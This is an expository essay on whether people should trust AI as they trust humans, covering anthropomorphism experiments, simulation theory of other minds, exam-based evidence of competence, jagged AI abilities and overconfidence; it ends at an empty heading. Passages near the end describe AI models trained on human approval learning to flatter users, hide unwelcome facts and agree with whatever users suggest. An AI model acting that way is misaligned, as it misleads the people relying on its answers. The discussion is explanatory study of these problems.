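Researchers can also test the other direction by making a machine seem more like a person. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) cites several earlier experiments that found this raises trust. In one, by Morana and colleagues, people trusted an investment chatbot more when its designers had made it more human-like.

Reani and colleagues' own experiment does not clearly support this. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot was called either "David" or "bot#156", had either a man's photograph or a picture of a computer, and wrote in either a warm, chatty style or a mechanical one. The chatty style made it seem more human by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photograph by 0.20, while the name made almost no difference. None of these features detectably affected trust in the chatbot's competence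 or goodwill.

People who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more. The correlation was .39 for trust in its competence and .59 for trust in its goodwill. Reani and colleagues take this as evidence that seeming human raises trust, but trusting the chatbot may have led people to rate it as more human.

The lack of a detectable effect is not strong evidence against them either. If the correlations did reflect cause and effect, the most human-like version should have scored only about 0.12 points higher than the most machine-like version on trust in its competence, and 0.24 points higher on trust in its goodwill. With about 157 people using each version, the margins of error were roughly 0.2 and 0.25, so the experiment could easily have missed effects of that size.

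Human-like features might also raise trust in one way and lower it in another. In the theoretical model that INSEAD Knowledge summarises, a system that seems able to choose for itself may look more capable and benevolent, but people are also more afraid that it will betray them. Either way, a name and a friendly tone suggest that a chatbot is like people in general, not that it thinks as a particular user does.

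Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, examined thinking more directly, using a 2025 survey in which 2,400 generative AI users in Japan said whether the AI's thought process, or the logical structure of its talk, was similar to their own. About 13% qualified as seeing a strong similarity, so the man's view of chatbots is not universal.

Shibuya compared these people with the rest on whether they had consulted an AI about something they couldn't tell other people. He also separated out users who said they liked not having to worry about what the AI thought of them, because it isn't human.

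| Users who | Number | Had consulted AI about something they couldn't tell others |
|---|---|---|
| saw no strong similarity and did not give its not being human as a reason | 1,986 | 8.9% |
| saw similarity only | 262 | 16.8% |
| gave its not being human as a reason only | 91 | 40.7% |
| did both | 61 | 52.5% |

Compared with the first group, people who saw only similarity had about twice the odds of such a disclosure, and people who valued only that the AI wasn't human had seven times the odds. Being unlike a person therefore seems to be an advantage, at least when it comes to secrets.

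Shibuya warns against reading this as cause and effect. The survey was done only once, so people may have come to see an AI as similar to themselves after confiding in it. The much larger figure for the AI not being human may be partly circular, since users who have told a chatbot their secrets are the ones most likely to say they like not having to worry about its opinion. Disclosure also isn't the same as trust, since someone may tell a secret to a stranger on a train because they'll never meet again.

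None of these studies varied how an AI reasons and then measured trust. A direct test would give everyone the same correct advice from the same chatbot. Some people would see it reason as they do, and others would see reasoning that was unfamiliar but equally clear. Participants would then decide whether to let the chatbot choose for them. Both kinds of reasoning would have to be equally clear because familiar reasoning is usually easier to follow, and people might trust it only for that reason.

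### Other reasons to prefer a human

People may worry that a machine will treat them as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this "uniqueness neglect" and found that people who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when the care was for someone else.

The second result is hard to explain by similarity of thinking. If I objected to an AI because it thinks differently from me, I should object whether it treats me or my neighbour, since it thinks the same way in both cases. But the evidence for uniqueness neglect is not entirely consistent. Pezzo, Brooks and Beckstead (2021), in *Effects of algorithm accuracy, convenience, and sense of uniqueness*, found that results differed between some measures of how unique people feel.

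Resistance to medical AI also has limits. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between providers that differed in accuracy, price and whether they were human. Whether a provider was human influenced their choices slightly more than accuracy did. However, accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and the researchers accept that people may choose an AI that is sufficiently better than the human.

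Another explanation is that people think machines can't feel. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, connected the aversion to how people perceive machines' minds. According to Gong and colleagues, Bigman and Gray found that people were more averse to AI than to doctors making medical decisions, whatever the outcome. This fits the explanation, because a good result wouldn't reassure people who object to what a machine lacks, but it fits other explanations too.

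This differs from saying that the machine thinks differently from people. A dog owner may be sure that her dog loves her without supposing that it reasons as she does. In the investment experiment, seeming human correlated more strongly with trust in the chatbot's goodwill than with trust in its competence, which somewhat favours the explanation based on feeling. But Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis found that how emotional a task seemed did not predict whether people would prefer AI for it.

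People may also want someone to hold responsible. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It* lists this among patients' reasons for trusting medical AI less, along with doubts about its performance and its attention to their individual needs. In one of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants no longer resisted medical AI when it only supported a human provider's decision. Patients in that position have someone to blame if the treatment goes wrong. But the provider might also notice what is unusual about them, care about them and think as they do, so the result doesn't show which of these the participants wanted.

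### How much does similarity explain?

The explanations overlap, so we can't divide the gap in trust among them. Feeling that his doctor is like him may lead a patient to expect her to notice what is unusual about his case and to care about it. Similarly, writing about how they differ from a recruiter could make people see the recruiter as colder or less fair, and either could lower trust.

In the recruiter experiment, general similarity accounts for an estimated third to half of the gap, with a wide margin of error. Similarity of thinking can be only part of that, perhaps a small part. It may matter mostly because it makes people feel they understand a decision, and a diagram or leaflet can produce the same feeling about a machine.

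The man with the thyroid complaint is probably mistaken if he thinks he prefers his doctor mainly because the doctor seems to think as he does. Suppose his clinic told him that the chatbot takes his full medical history into account and that a doctor makes the final decision. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that he would be much less reluctant to use the chatbot, even though it would think no more like him than before.

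## Is a shared way of thinking a good reason for trust?

When someone thinks as we do, we can better predict what they will do, especially in situations where we have never seen them act. This is a limited reason for trust, because thinking alike doesn't show that they mean well or are competent. For an AI, enough direct testing could outweigh evidence that it thinks as we do.

A reason can be good even if it isn't what moves people. The man with the thyroid complaint may trust his doctor mainly because she is accountable and seems to care, and he may still be right that her thinking as he does counts in her favour. Philosophers and AI researchers have each supplied parts of the case for this. Put together, it has four steps:

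1. Other people have minds like mine.
2. I can therefore predict them by using my own mind as a model.
3. The likeness goes deep, so my predictions hold up even in unfamiliar situations.
4. An AI may lack this likeness, so the same good behaviour tells me less about it.

### From one's own mind to other minds

In 1865 the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked how he could know that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had minds. Philosophers call his answer the argument from analogy. He knew that his own feelings depended on his body and made him behave in certain ways. Other people had bodies like his and behaved as he did, so he concluded that they had feelings too. A patient reasons this way if his doctor shuts her finger in a drawer and yelps, and he concludes that it hurt.

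The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Other Minds* describes three objections to the argument from analogy. Nobody can check the conclusion, because nobody can have another person's feelings. The argument also generalises from a single case. And it assumes that people learn what pain is by looking inward, which Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, thought was a mistake. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* illustrates the single-case objection with two hundred similar cars on a freeway. If one has a box of tissues on the front seat, that is a very weak reason to think the others do.

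Alec Hyslop replies that one case can be enough if it reveals a cause. The state of my body does seem to produce my feelings, whereas a car's wheels and engine don't put tissues on its seat. Similar causes have similar effects, so a similar bodily state in you should produce similar feelings. Hyslop warns against inferring similar causes from similar effects, because behaviour like mine might have a purely physical cause.

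His warning applies to a chatbot, which may write, just as the doctor would, that it is sorry to hear how tired the patient has been. Those words are a similar effect, but the patient can't point to a similar body as a similar cause.

There are other ways to justify a belief in other minds. Robert Pargetter treats minds much as physicists treat electrons, as things we can't observe that best explain what we do observe. His argument can cover animals and other beings that think quite differently from us, so in principle it could cover a chatbot. But it is less helpful for understanding how the chatbot thinks. Pargetter dismisses as implausible the idea that other people's mental states are of an entirely different kind from his own, but that idea is harder to dismiss for a chatbot.

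### Using one's own mind as a model

To trust his doctor, the patient needs some idea of how she will think and act, beyond knowing that she has a mind. In the 1980s the philosophers Jane Heal, Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman argued that people mostly work this out by mental simulation, which means imagining themselves in the other person's position and reasoning from there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and aims, decides what she would do, and expects the opponent to do the same. Similarly, a patient who wonders whether his doctor will admit to an embarrassing error in his notes can imagine having made the error himself.

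In a passage quoted in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Heal compared this to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. Engineers can apply measurements of the model to the real aircraft, provided the two respond to wind in the same way. She wrote that we rely on "the similar functioning of our minds" when we predict people.

Goldman stated the conditions more exactly in *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989), which Davies quotes in *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994). Goldman says a simulation can be accurate if the process that drives it is the same as the process in the target, or similar enough, and if the simulator starts from similar mental states. The simulator doesn't need to know how the process works. Gordon added that the simulator has to adjust for relevant differences. For example, a patient who hates needles shouldn't expect his doctor to avoid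 ordering a blood test.

Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation could work without a theory. He pointed out that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagined would depend on how much he knew about bridges. Goldman's conditions explain why simulating people is different. Dennett's mind had processes that work like other people's, but none that work like a bridge. It is much less clear whether any of us has processes that work like a chatbot's.

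### Why human minds are alike

The case so far depends on human minds working alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, gives an evolutionary reason to think they do. Complex biological machinery, such as an eye or the brain circuits behind fear, depends on many genes working together. If a piece of machinery needs six genes, and one person in ten has each gene, independently of the others, then only one person in a million has all six (0.1⁶ = 0.000001). The machinery would almost never work, so natural selection would have almost no chance to favour it.

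Evolution therefore has to build such machinery one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, then B gives little advantage until nearly every member of the species has A. By the time dozens of genes work together, practically every member has the whole set. Birds of one species may differ in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes.

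A language model does not share this ancestry, so common descent gives us no reason to expect it to use the same procedures, though it may have learned some of them from human text.

Some commenters on the post thought its argument too strict, pointing out that two variants of a gene can coexist indefinitely if each is an advantage only while it is rare. One also argued that gene B can start to spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm to the rest. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), an essay written in reply, adds that 50,000 years may be too short for new complex machinery to evolve but is long enough for old machinery to disappear. Some biologists reject the idea of a universal human nature altogether. In *Plea for human nature*, Machery quotes Michael Ghiselin calling it "a superstition".

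These objections don't show that one human's mind is as foreign to another's as a chatbot's might be. A species can have both a common psychology and inherited differences between individuals. Tooby and Cosmides argue in *On Universality and Uniqueness* that evolution produced both.

Culture is a bigger problem for the man's argument. *Beyond Newton* criticises cognitive scientists for assuming a single universal human mind when so many of our skills come from the culture we grow up in. Medical skills are an example. He and his doctor both inherited the capacity for fear and for planning, but only she went to medical school and learned to diagnose thyroid disease. So they don't share the part of her thinking that matters most to her diagnosis. He can better judge whether she is hiding something or rushing at the end of a long day than whether she has read his symptoms correctly.

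### Holding the same thought

In *Gemini modeling* (2022), posted under the name tsvibt, the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tries to say exactly what likeness gives us. He describes a woman called Alice who usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she comes downstairs but doesn't get out a bowl. Then she sees green bananas on the counter and goes to the cupboard for the Cheerios. Most of us can work out that Alice thought the Cheerios had run out, realised from the bananas that Bob had been to the shop, and concluded that he had bought more.

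He argues that we can explain this because we can hold the same thought Alice held, "There are Cheerios in the cupboard." Our thought is a twin of hers (*gemini* is Latin for "twins") and leads us to the same conclusions. We can also ask what she would have done if Bob had lied to her about the shopping. With a tree, by contrast, we can represent its weight and work out where it will fall, but nothing in our heads does what weight does in a tree.

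A thought has these consequences only in the right surroundings. Benson-Tilsen compares it to a gene. A human gene put into a mouse embryo interacts with the mouse's other genes and helps to build an animal, to some extent as it would in a human, but it does neither in a laboratory machine that only copies DNA. Likewise, a belief about Cheerios sends Alice to the cupboard only because she gets hungry, remembers where the cupboard is and can draw conclusions. Human minds are similar enough for a belief to have much the same effects in each.

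An AI might reach human ability by a different route. It could then have quite different goals and habits of inference, so its thought about the patient's thyroid might lead to something he would never expect, even if he would put the thought in the same words. He would have to treat the AI as a black box, watching what it does and expecting it to keep doing the same. Benson-Tilsen thinks this fails when circumstances change. The patterns we notice from outside are usually shallow, and we don't know which will hold in new conditions because we don't know what produces them.

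Suppose the man's clinic starts earning a fee for every scan it orders. He has never seen his doctor in this situation, but he knows how a fee affects someone who wants money and wants to think well of herself. He can guess that she may order a few extra scans in doubtful cases but won't order one for a sprained finger. If the clinic tells its chatbot about the fee, he has much less basis for a guess. He can't tell from its thousand good answers last year whether it will ignore the fee or recommend a scan to everyone.

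Benson-Tilsen grants several exceptions to the argument. Watching from outside can be enough if circumstances don't change. Some subjects also lead very different minds towards the same conclusions, as mathematics does, because a valid proof is valid whoever finds it. This is only partly true of medicine, where the facts about thyroid hormone limit what any competent diagnostician can conclude but don't settle how much to tell a frightened patient. Benson-Tilsen also allows that the whole argument may be wrong, since an AI might be easy to understand without sharing the sources of human ability.

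### What passing an exam shows

In 2026, David Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the blog *The Real AI*, applied a similar idea to professional exams. Nobody can test a person or an AI on everything, so we infer a lot from a few results. When a human passes the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise, we infer that she has much of the knowledge and skill the work requires. He argues that we can infer less about an AI from a pass.

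A person taking a law exam can't memorise every past paper, so she has to learn how to apply the law. People who can do that can usually also listen to a client and notice when his story doesn't make sense. An AI may be able to pass the exam without these other abilities.

Suppose 200 humans take the exam, and 100 of them would be competent lawyers. If 90 of the competent candidates and 10 of the others pass, then 90 of the 100 people who pass are competent. A pass therefore raises our confidence that a candidate would be competent from 50% to 90%.

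Now suppose 200 AI systems take the same exam, and half of them would again be competent in practice. Again, 90 of the competent ones pass. But 60 of the incompetent ones pass too, because they are good at exams and bad at the rest of the job. Only 90 of the 150 systems that pass are competent, so a pass raises our confidence that a system is competent from 50% to just 60%.

If we start from even odds that a candidate is competent, our confidence after a pass is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of competent candidates who pass and *b* is the share of incompetent ones who do. The human and the AI have the same *a* and may have the same score, so they differ only in *b*.

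The remedy is to test the AI on the job itself. Suppose we then have the 150 systems that passed advise simulated clients, from the first interview to the final letter. If 90% of the competent systems and 20% of the incompetent ones pass this test, 81 competent and 12 incompetent systems remain, and our confidence that a remaining system is competent rises to 81/93, or about 87%.

| Candidate and test | Competent candidates who pass | Incompetent candidates who pass | Confidence after a pass |
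|---|---|---|---|
| Human, bar exam | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| AI, bar exam | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| AI, test of practice after passing the bar exam | 90% | 20% | 87% |

The last row assumes that, among equally competent systems, those that passed the exam are no more likely than the others to pass the test of practice. More exams would not work as well. Six passes would raise our confidence to about 92% if the exams were independent, but a system that passed the first without being able to do the job would probably pass the other five in the same way.

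The 10% pass rate we assumed for incompetent humans is probably too low. Daily Journal's *Counselor at law* cites research on the language model GPT-4 in which the researchers acknowledged that the bar exam's tasks, particularly its multiple-choice questions, don't reflect the work of practising lawyers. If 30% of incompetent humans passed, a pass would raise our confidence in a human to only 75%, and her advantage over the AI would be half as large.

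Best Law Firms' *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* reports that o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, received eight law school grades from B to A+. It contrasts such results with costly AI errors in court. Those errors show that good exam results and bad legal work can coexist, but we would need to know how often they do, and nobody has that figure.

### Likeness without goodwill

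Being able to predict someone is different from knowing that he means well. A fraudster can deceive his victims because he thinks much as they do. He can tell what will reassure a worried pensioner by imagining what would reassure himself. Similarly, a chess player may put himself in his opponent's place in order to win. The Stanford entry on simulation calls this a kind of empathy, but adds that it implies no sympathy or benevolence.

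One reply, which Krueger argues for, is that humans evolved to notice subtle signs of dishonesty, such as nervousness, that most people find hard to hide. An AI may not show these signs. Training for human approval can also teach it to flatter people or hide unwelcome facts, so he thinks a trustworthy manner is weaker evidence in an AI than in a person. This seems right about AI, but it only weakly supports trust in humans, because the people we most need to detect have learned not to look nervous.

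A better reply is that we know what to guard against in a mind like ours. The patient knows that money, pride and the fear of blame can corrupt a doctor, because they could corrupt him. He can ask whether she earns anything from the scan, and get a second opinion if she does. He may not know what to ask about a chatbot, because its motives, if it has any, may be ones that no person has.

Another objection is that likeness can't explain why a patient should ask his doctor about his thyroid and not the man who repairs his boiler. Both have human minds, but the doctor also has medical training, a record with other patients and a licence that she could lose. In other cases, people trust each other because they share a danger. For example, a pilot has a strong reason to land safely because she is on the plane too.

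Someone who shares the patient's view could answer that these safeguards work only because people are alike. The threat of losing her licence restrains the doctor because, like most people, she wants to keep her income and reputation. We can use her good record to predict how careful she will be next year because we roughly understand what made her careful last year. On this view, likeness makes the other evidence more informative, as it does a human's exam result.

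A sceptic might accept this and still point out that an AI can have safeguards too. Patients can sue the company that sells a chatbot. If thousands of patients use the same version, researchers can collect far more cases than any one doctor sees. They can also test the chatbot on one patient's symptoms a hundred times with small changes, which no doctor would agree to do. The sceptic has a point, although this evidence loses some of its value each time the company updates the model.

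### Trusting things that are unlike us

The doctor herself relies on a laboratory analyser, which doesn't think and has no concepts or drives. If she suspects an underactive thyroid but the blood test is clearly normal, she will probably change her mind. She trusts the analyser because technicians have checked it against samples whose contents they knew, and because chemists understand how it works.

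People also depend on animals. According to *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, border collies learn a new command after about five repetitions and then respond correctly 95% of the time, while basset hounds need 80 to 100 repetitions and respond correctly only 25% of the time. The two breeds are about equally unlike us, so a shepherd who trusts a collie must base that trust on how collies behave.

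But analysers and sheepdogs have narrow jobs. The analyser has no discretion over what it measures, and the sheepdog has little over where the sheep should go. Their circumstances stay much the same, so their past behaviour is a good guide to what they will do next. Dogs are also mammals, and a shepherd can recognise fear or excitement in them.

How much likeness matters therefore depends on the job. A chatbot that only flags abnormal thyroid results is much like the analyser, and a few thousand checked results could justify relying on it. If it managed the man's treatment for years and decided when to involve a doctor, it would eventually encounter situations that nobody had tested.

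Simulation may not be the main way people understand each other. According to its chief rival, the theory theory, we predict people by applying a mostly unspoken theory of how minds work. One of its rules might be that someone who wants a newspaper and believes the corner shop sells them will go there. We don't have to resemble something to apply a rule to it. Engineers can predict how an aeroplane will behave by calculating from aerodynamics, without building a model. If we understand people this way, we could in principle learn a theory of chatbots too.

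Experiments with children haven't settled which account is right. In a well-known experiment that Davies describes, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box, but three- to four-year-olds point to the cupboard. Theory theorists think the older children have a better theory of belief, while simulation theorists think they have become better at imagining another person's position. Davies considered the evidence inconclusive in 1993, and many researchers have since combined the two accounts. The philosopher Robins argues that Goldman's version of simulation is a kind of theory theory.

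Likeness would still matter if the theory theory were correct. Children develop their theory mostly by watching and listening to people, so it is a theory of human minds and may fail without warning when they apply it to a chatbot. Researchers would have to develop and test another theory for chatbots, which may be possible, but the patient doesn't have one now. According to the person model theory, which the Stanford entry on other minds describes, people switch between simulation, theory and other methods depending partly on how similar the other person is to them.

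Simulation can also mislead us about humans, which may help explain the illusion of understanding that Bonezzi and colleagues found. A voter who finds the choice between two candidates obvious may be astonished when her neighbour votes for the other.

Thinking alike also makes people less able to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose that the doctor and a colleague each miss a certain rare disease in one case out of five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in only one case out of 25. But if they think exactly alike, they will both miss it in the same one case out of five, so the second opinion won't catch anything the doctor missed.

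### A human mind in a computer

Being human and thinking as I do usually go together, but an imaginary case can separate them. Suppose engineers scanned the doctor's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce what each neuron does and how it affects the others. Nobody can do this with a human brain today. If it worked, the result, called a brain emulation, would have the doctor's concepts, memories and habits of inference. It would be artificial, but it would differ from her only at Marr's third level, the physical material.

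Most of the case for trusting the doctor would also apply to the emulation. Goldman's conditions require a similar process and similar starting states, but not biological cells. The emulation would have the mental machinery that evolution gave the doctor, because the engineers would have copied it. If they emulated 200 aspiring lawyers, the incompetent emulations should pass the bar exam no more often than the incompetent originals, so a pass would be as good evidence of competence as it is for a human.

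Mill's argument is harder to apply, because the emulation would not have a human body. Hyslop's version depends on whether the same pattern of activity in a computer counts as a similar cause, and philosophers disagree about that. But these doubts are about whether the emulation would feel anything, and the patient could predict its advice either way.

If he trusts the doctor but not the emulation, her way of thinking can't be his whole reason. He might also consider that the emulation would not share his physical vulnerability, and that its owner could copy it, edit it or run it a thousand times faster than a brain. It would think like a human in circumstances no human has experienced, so his predictions about it might be less reliable.

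Humans can also think very differently from one another. Fost, in *Are there psychological species?*, describes people whose ways of thinking, feeling and judging are so incompatible that "they may as well live on different planets". If the man and his doctor were that different, he could hardly predict what the doctor would do, even though both are human. He might find it easier to guess what an emulation of his own sister would say.

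## What happens when people judge AI as they would judge a person?

People tend to expect an AI to struggle where a person would. This can mislead them, because a language model can do expert work and still fail at something most people find easy. People correct this mistake only slowly with practice. But the two main studies of the mistake used models from 2023, and newer experiments have had conflicting results on how much it affects what people do.

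### What one answer suggests about the next

A patient who has seen a chatbot explain a blood test correctly may have to guess whether it can also work out a dose. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured guesses of this kind. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 sets of test tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

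For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change. People were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one.

The researchers then trained a small language model to predict people's revised estimates, and compared its predictions with how eight models performed. Let *b* be the probability people would assign to a model answering a question correctly. That model scores *b* if it gets the question right and α(1 − *b*) if it gets it wrong, so it scores well when people expect its successes and its failures. A larger α penalizes misplaced trust more heavily. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, while an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. Dividing by the highest possible score puts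 every result between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for four of the eight models.

| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | User wants to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first when both kinds of error carried the same penalty and last when the penalty for misplaced trust was very high. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

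But the reversal is tiny. The scores in the last column depend almost entirely on the questions each model got wrong. They imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, about 61%. The scores also don't reflect how many mistakes each model makes, and GPT-4 makes fewer.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A student who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably give it single-variable ones too, and more of the answers he gets will be wrong than if he had used the first model.

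Vafa and colleagues asked only about language models, so we can't tell from their results whether people judge these models by human standards or are just bad at predicting them.

### Is what is hard for people hard for AI?

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suspected that people project human difficulty onto AI, assuming that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. In their model, how hard someone thinks a task is for an AI equals λ × (its difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (its real difficulty for the AI). Someone with a λ of 0 doesn't project at all, and someone with a λ of 1 assumes that every task is as hard for the AI as it is for humans.

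Projecting human difficulty onto AI matters because we learn more from some mistakes than from others. Suppose a strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 60% and 10%. A teacher thinks the pupil in front of her is equally likely to be either one. If he fails an easy problem, the chance that he is the strong pupil falls from 50% to 11%. If he fails a hard one instead, it falls only to 31%. This reasoning is sound for pupils but goes wrong for an AI if different problems are hard for it.

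To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and the average person solved 67%. The number of people who failed a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would fail it.

Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. When the share of people who had failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, participants expected a person's chance of success to be 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's to be 3.2 points lower. So they expected problems that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, but the effect was only about half as large. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Raux told the podcast Colloquy that people's expectations of humans were fairly accurate, but that they overestimated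 AI on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

In another experiment, 117 participants spent 60 rounds giving problems to either an AI or a human and seeing whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only humans.

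When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants used it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Human-like features may therefore make people trust an AI more and judge its abilities less accurately.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might make the same mistake. An answer about baby food is equally useless and much stranger. About 900 current or expecting parents read real conversations containing one kind of error or the other. The strange errors reduced their trust by 75% more than the humanlike ones. After reading, 39% of the parents who saw strange errors asked for a link to the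 chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike errors.

Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or roughly 6 and 15 people. But if the strangeness alone put these parents off, they made a mistake. Raux says that Dewey's answers were helpful 95% of the time, and a parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice the error at once. A wrong answer that a person might have given could be more dangerous, because it is easier to believe.

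### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated Vafa and colleagues' comparison using models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested the more general idea that people punish an AI more for mistakes a person wouldn't make, and their results are mixed.

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when it missed someone a human would easily have seen.

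In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied what people do as well as what they say. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing that a success would earn them 50 cents. They bid 23 cents on average if the tool had failed at simple diagrams and 25 cents if it had failed at complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

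Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange abilities as long as they can predict them. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. In this experiment, "it fails at simple diagrams" was as easy to learn as "it fails at complex ones", but real chatbots' failures rarely follow such a simple pattern.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found only weak evidence. After an AI made what looked like an obvious mistake, participants changed their minds in response to its next advice 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for some people rarely changing their minds.

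### Uneven ability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current AI "jagged". Leading systems match or exceed experts on tests that include graduate-level science questions, yet fail at some basic tasks.

A well-known example began as a post on the social network Mastodon. Its author had told chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four chatbots he tried said to walk, though he would need the car there to wash it. *BrainBench* (2026) describes a larger test in which most of 53 models made the same mistake.

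The answer can also depend on details that wouldn't affect a person. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a version of the question right 100 times out of 100 when its only instructions were to reason in a set structure. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Seeing a chatbot pass this test once therefore doesn't show that it would pass with a different prompt.

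Vision provides a clearer example. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 85 picture puzzles, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting patches of cloth with a certain outline. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, even though it led most rankings for reasoning and programming. Systems that could write and run their own image-analysis programs did better, but scored only 24.7% to 50.6%.

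The researchers designed these puzzles so that nobody could solve them from a description in words, which makes them especially hard for language models. But people do similar things at work, such as comparing two heart traces. If a colleague wrote excellent software, we would assume she could follow a rope with her eyes. A patient who makes the same assumption about a chatbot might upload a chart of his test results and believe whatever it says about the curve.

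Later models have closed some gaps of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

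AI also struggles with physical tasks. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models on controlling a robot, and found that all of them still had trouble with precise arrangements and tasks of several steps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. It is unclear whether models released since July do better on the picture puzzles. The speed of change is a problem for users, because what they learned about a chatbot in spring may be wrong by autumn.

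### Confidence and flattery

We also judge people by their manner, including how certain they sound. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right 70% of the time. She says she is certain in 80% of the cases where she is right, but in only 20% of those where she is wrong. When she says she is certain, the chance that she is right rises to about 90%. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 70% of the time, but sounds certain in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. When it sounds certain, the chance that it is right rises to only about 71%.

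The evidence suggests that language models are closer to the second case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes research from 2024 in which models mostly rated their confidence at 80% to 100%, regardless of their accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models from three families to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success. But the models had to answer without reasoning first, so this result may not hold for models that reason before answering.

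Training on human approval can make this worse, because it can reward wrong answers for sounding sure or candid. It can also produce sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear.

A slight preference among the people who rate answers can have a large effect on a model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and raters choose it 55% of the time. In the scoring formula described earlier, the agreeable answer scores about 0.2 points higher. At its optimum, the standard version of this training multiplies the odds of giving the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that used to agree with users half the time in such cases would agree about 88% of the time.

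This would mislead a patient who treats agreement as evidence. If he tells his doctor he suspects a thyroid problem and she agrees, he has some reason to be more confident, because she would probably have told him if she disagreed. A chatbot trained this way might have agreed with almost anything he suggested.

### Fluent wording

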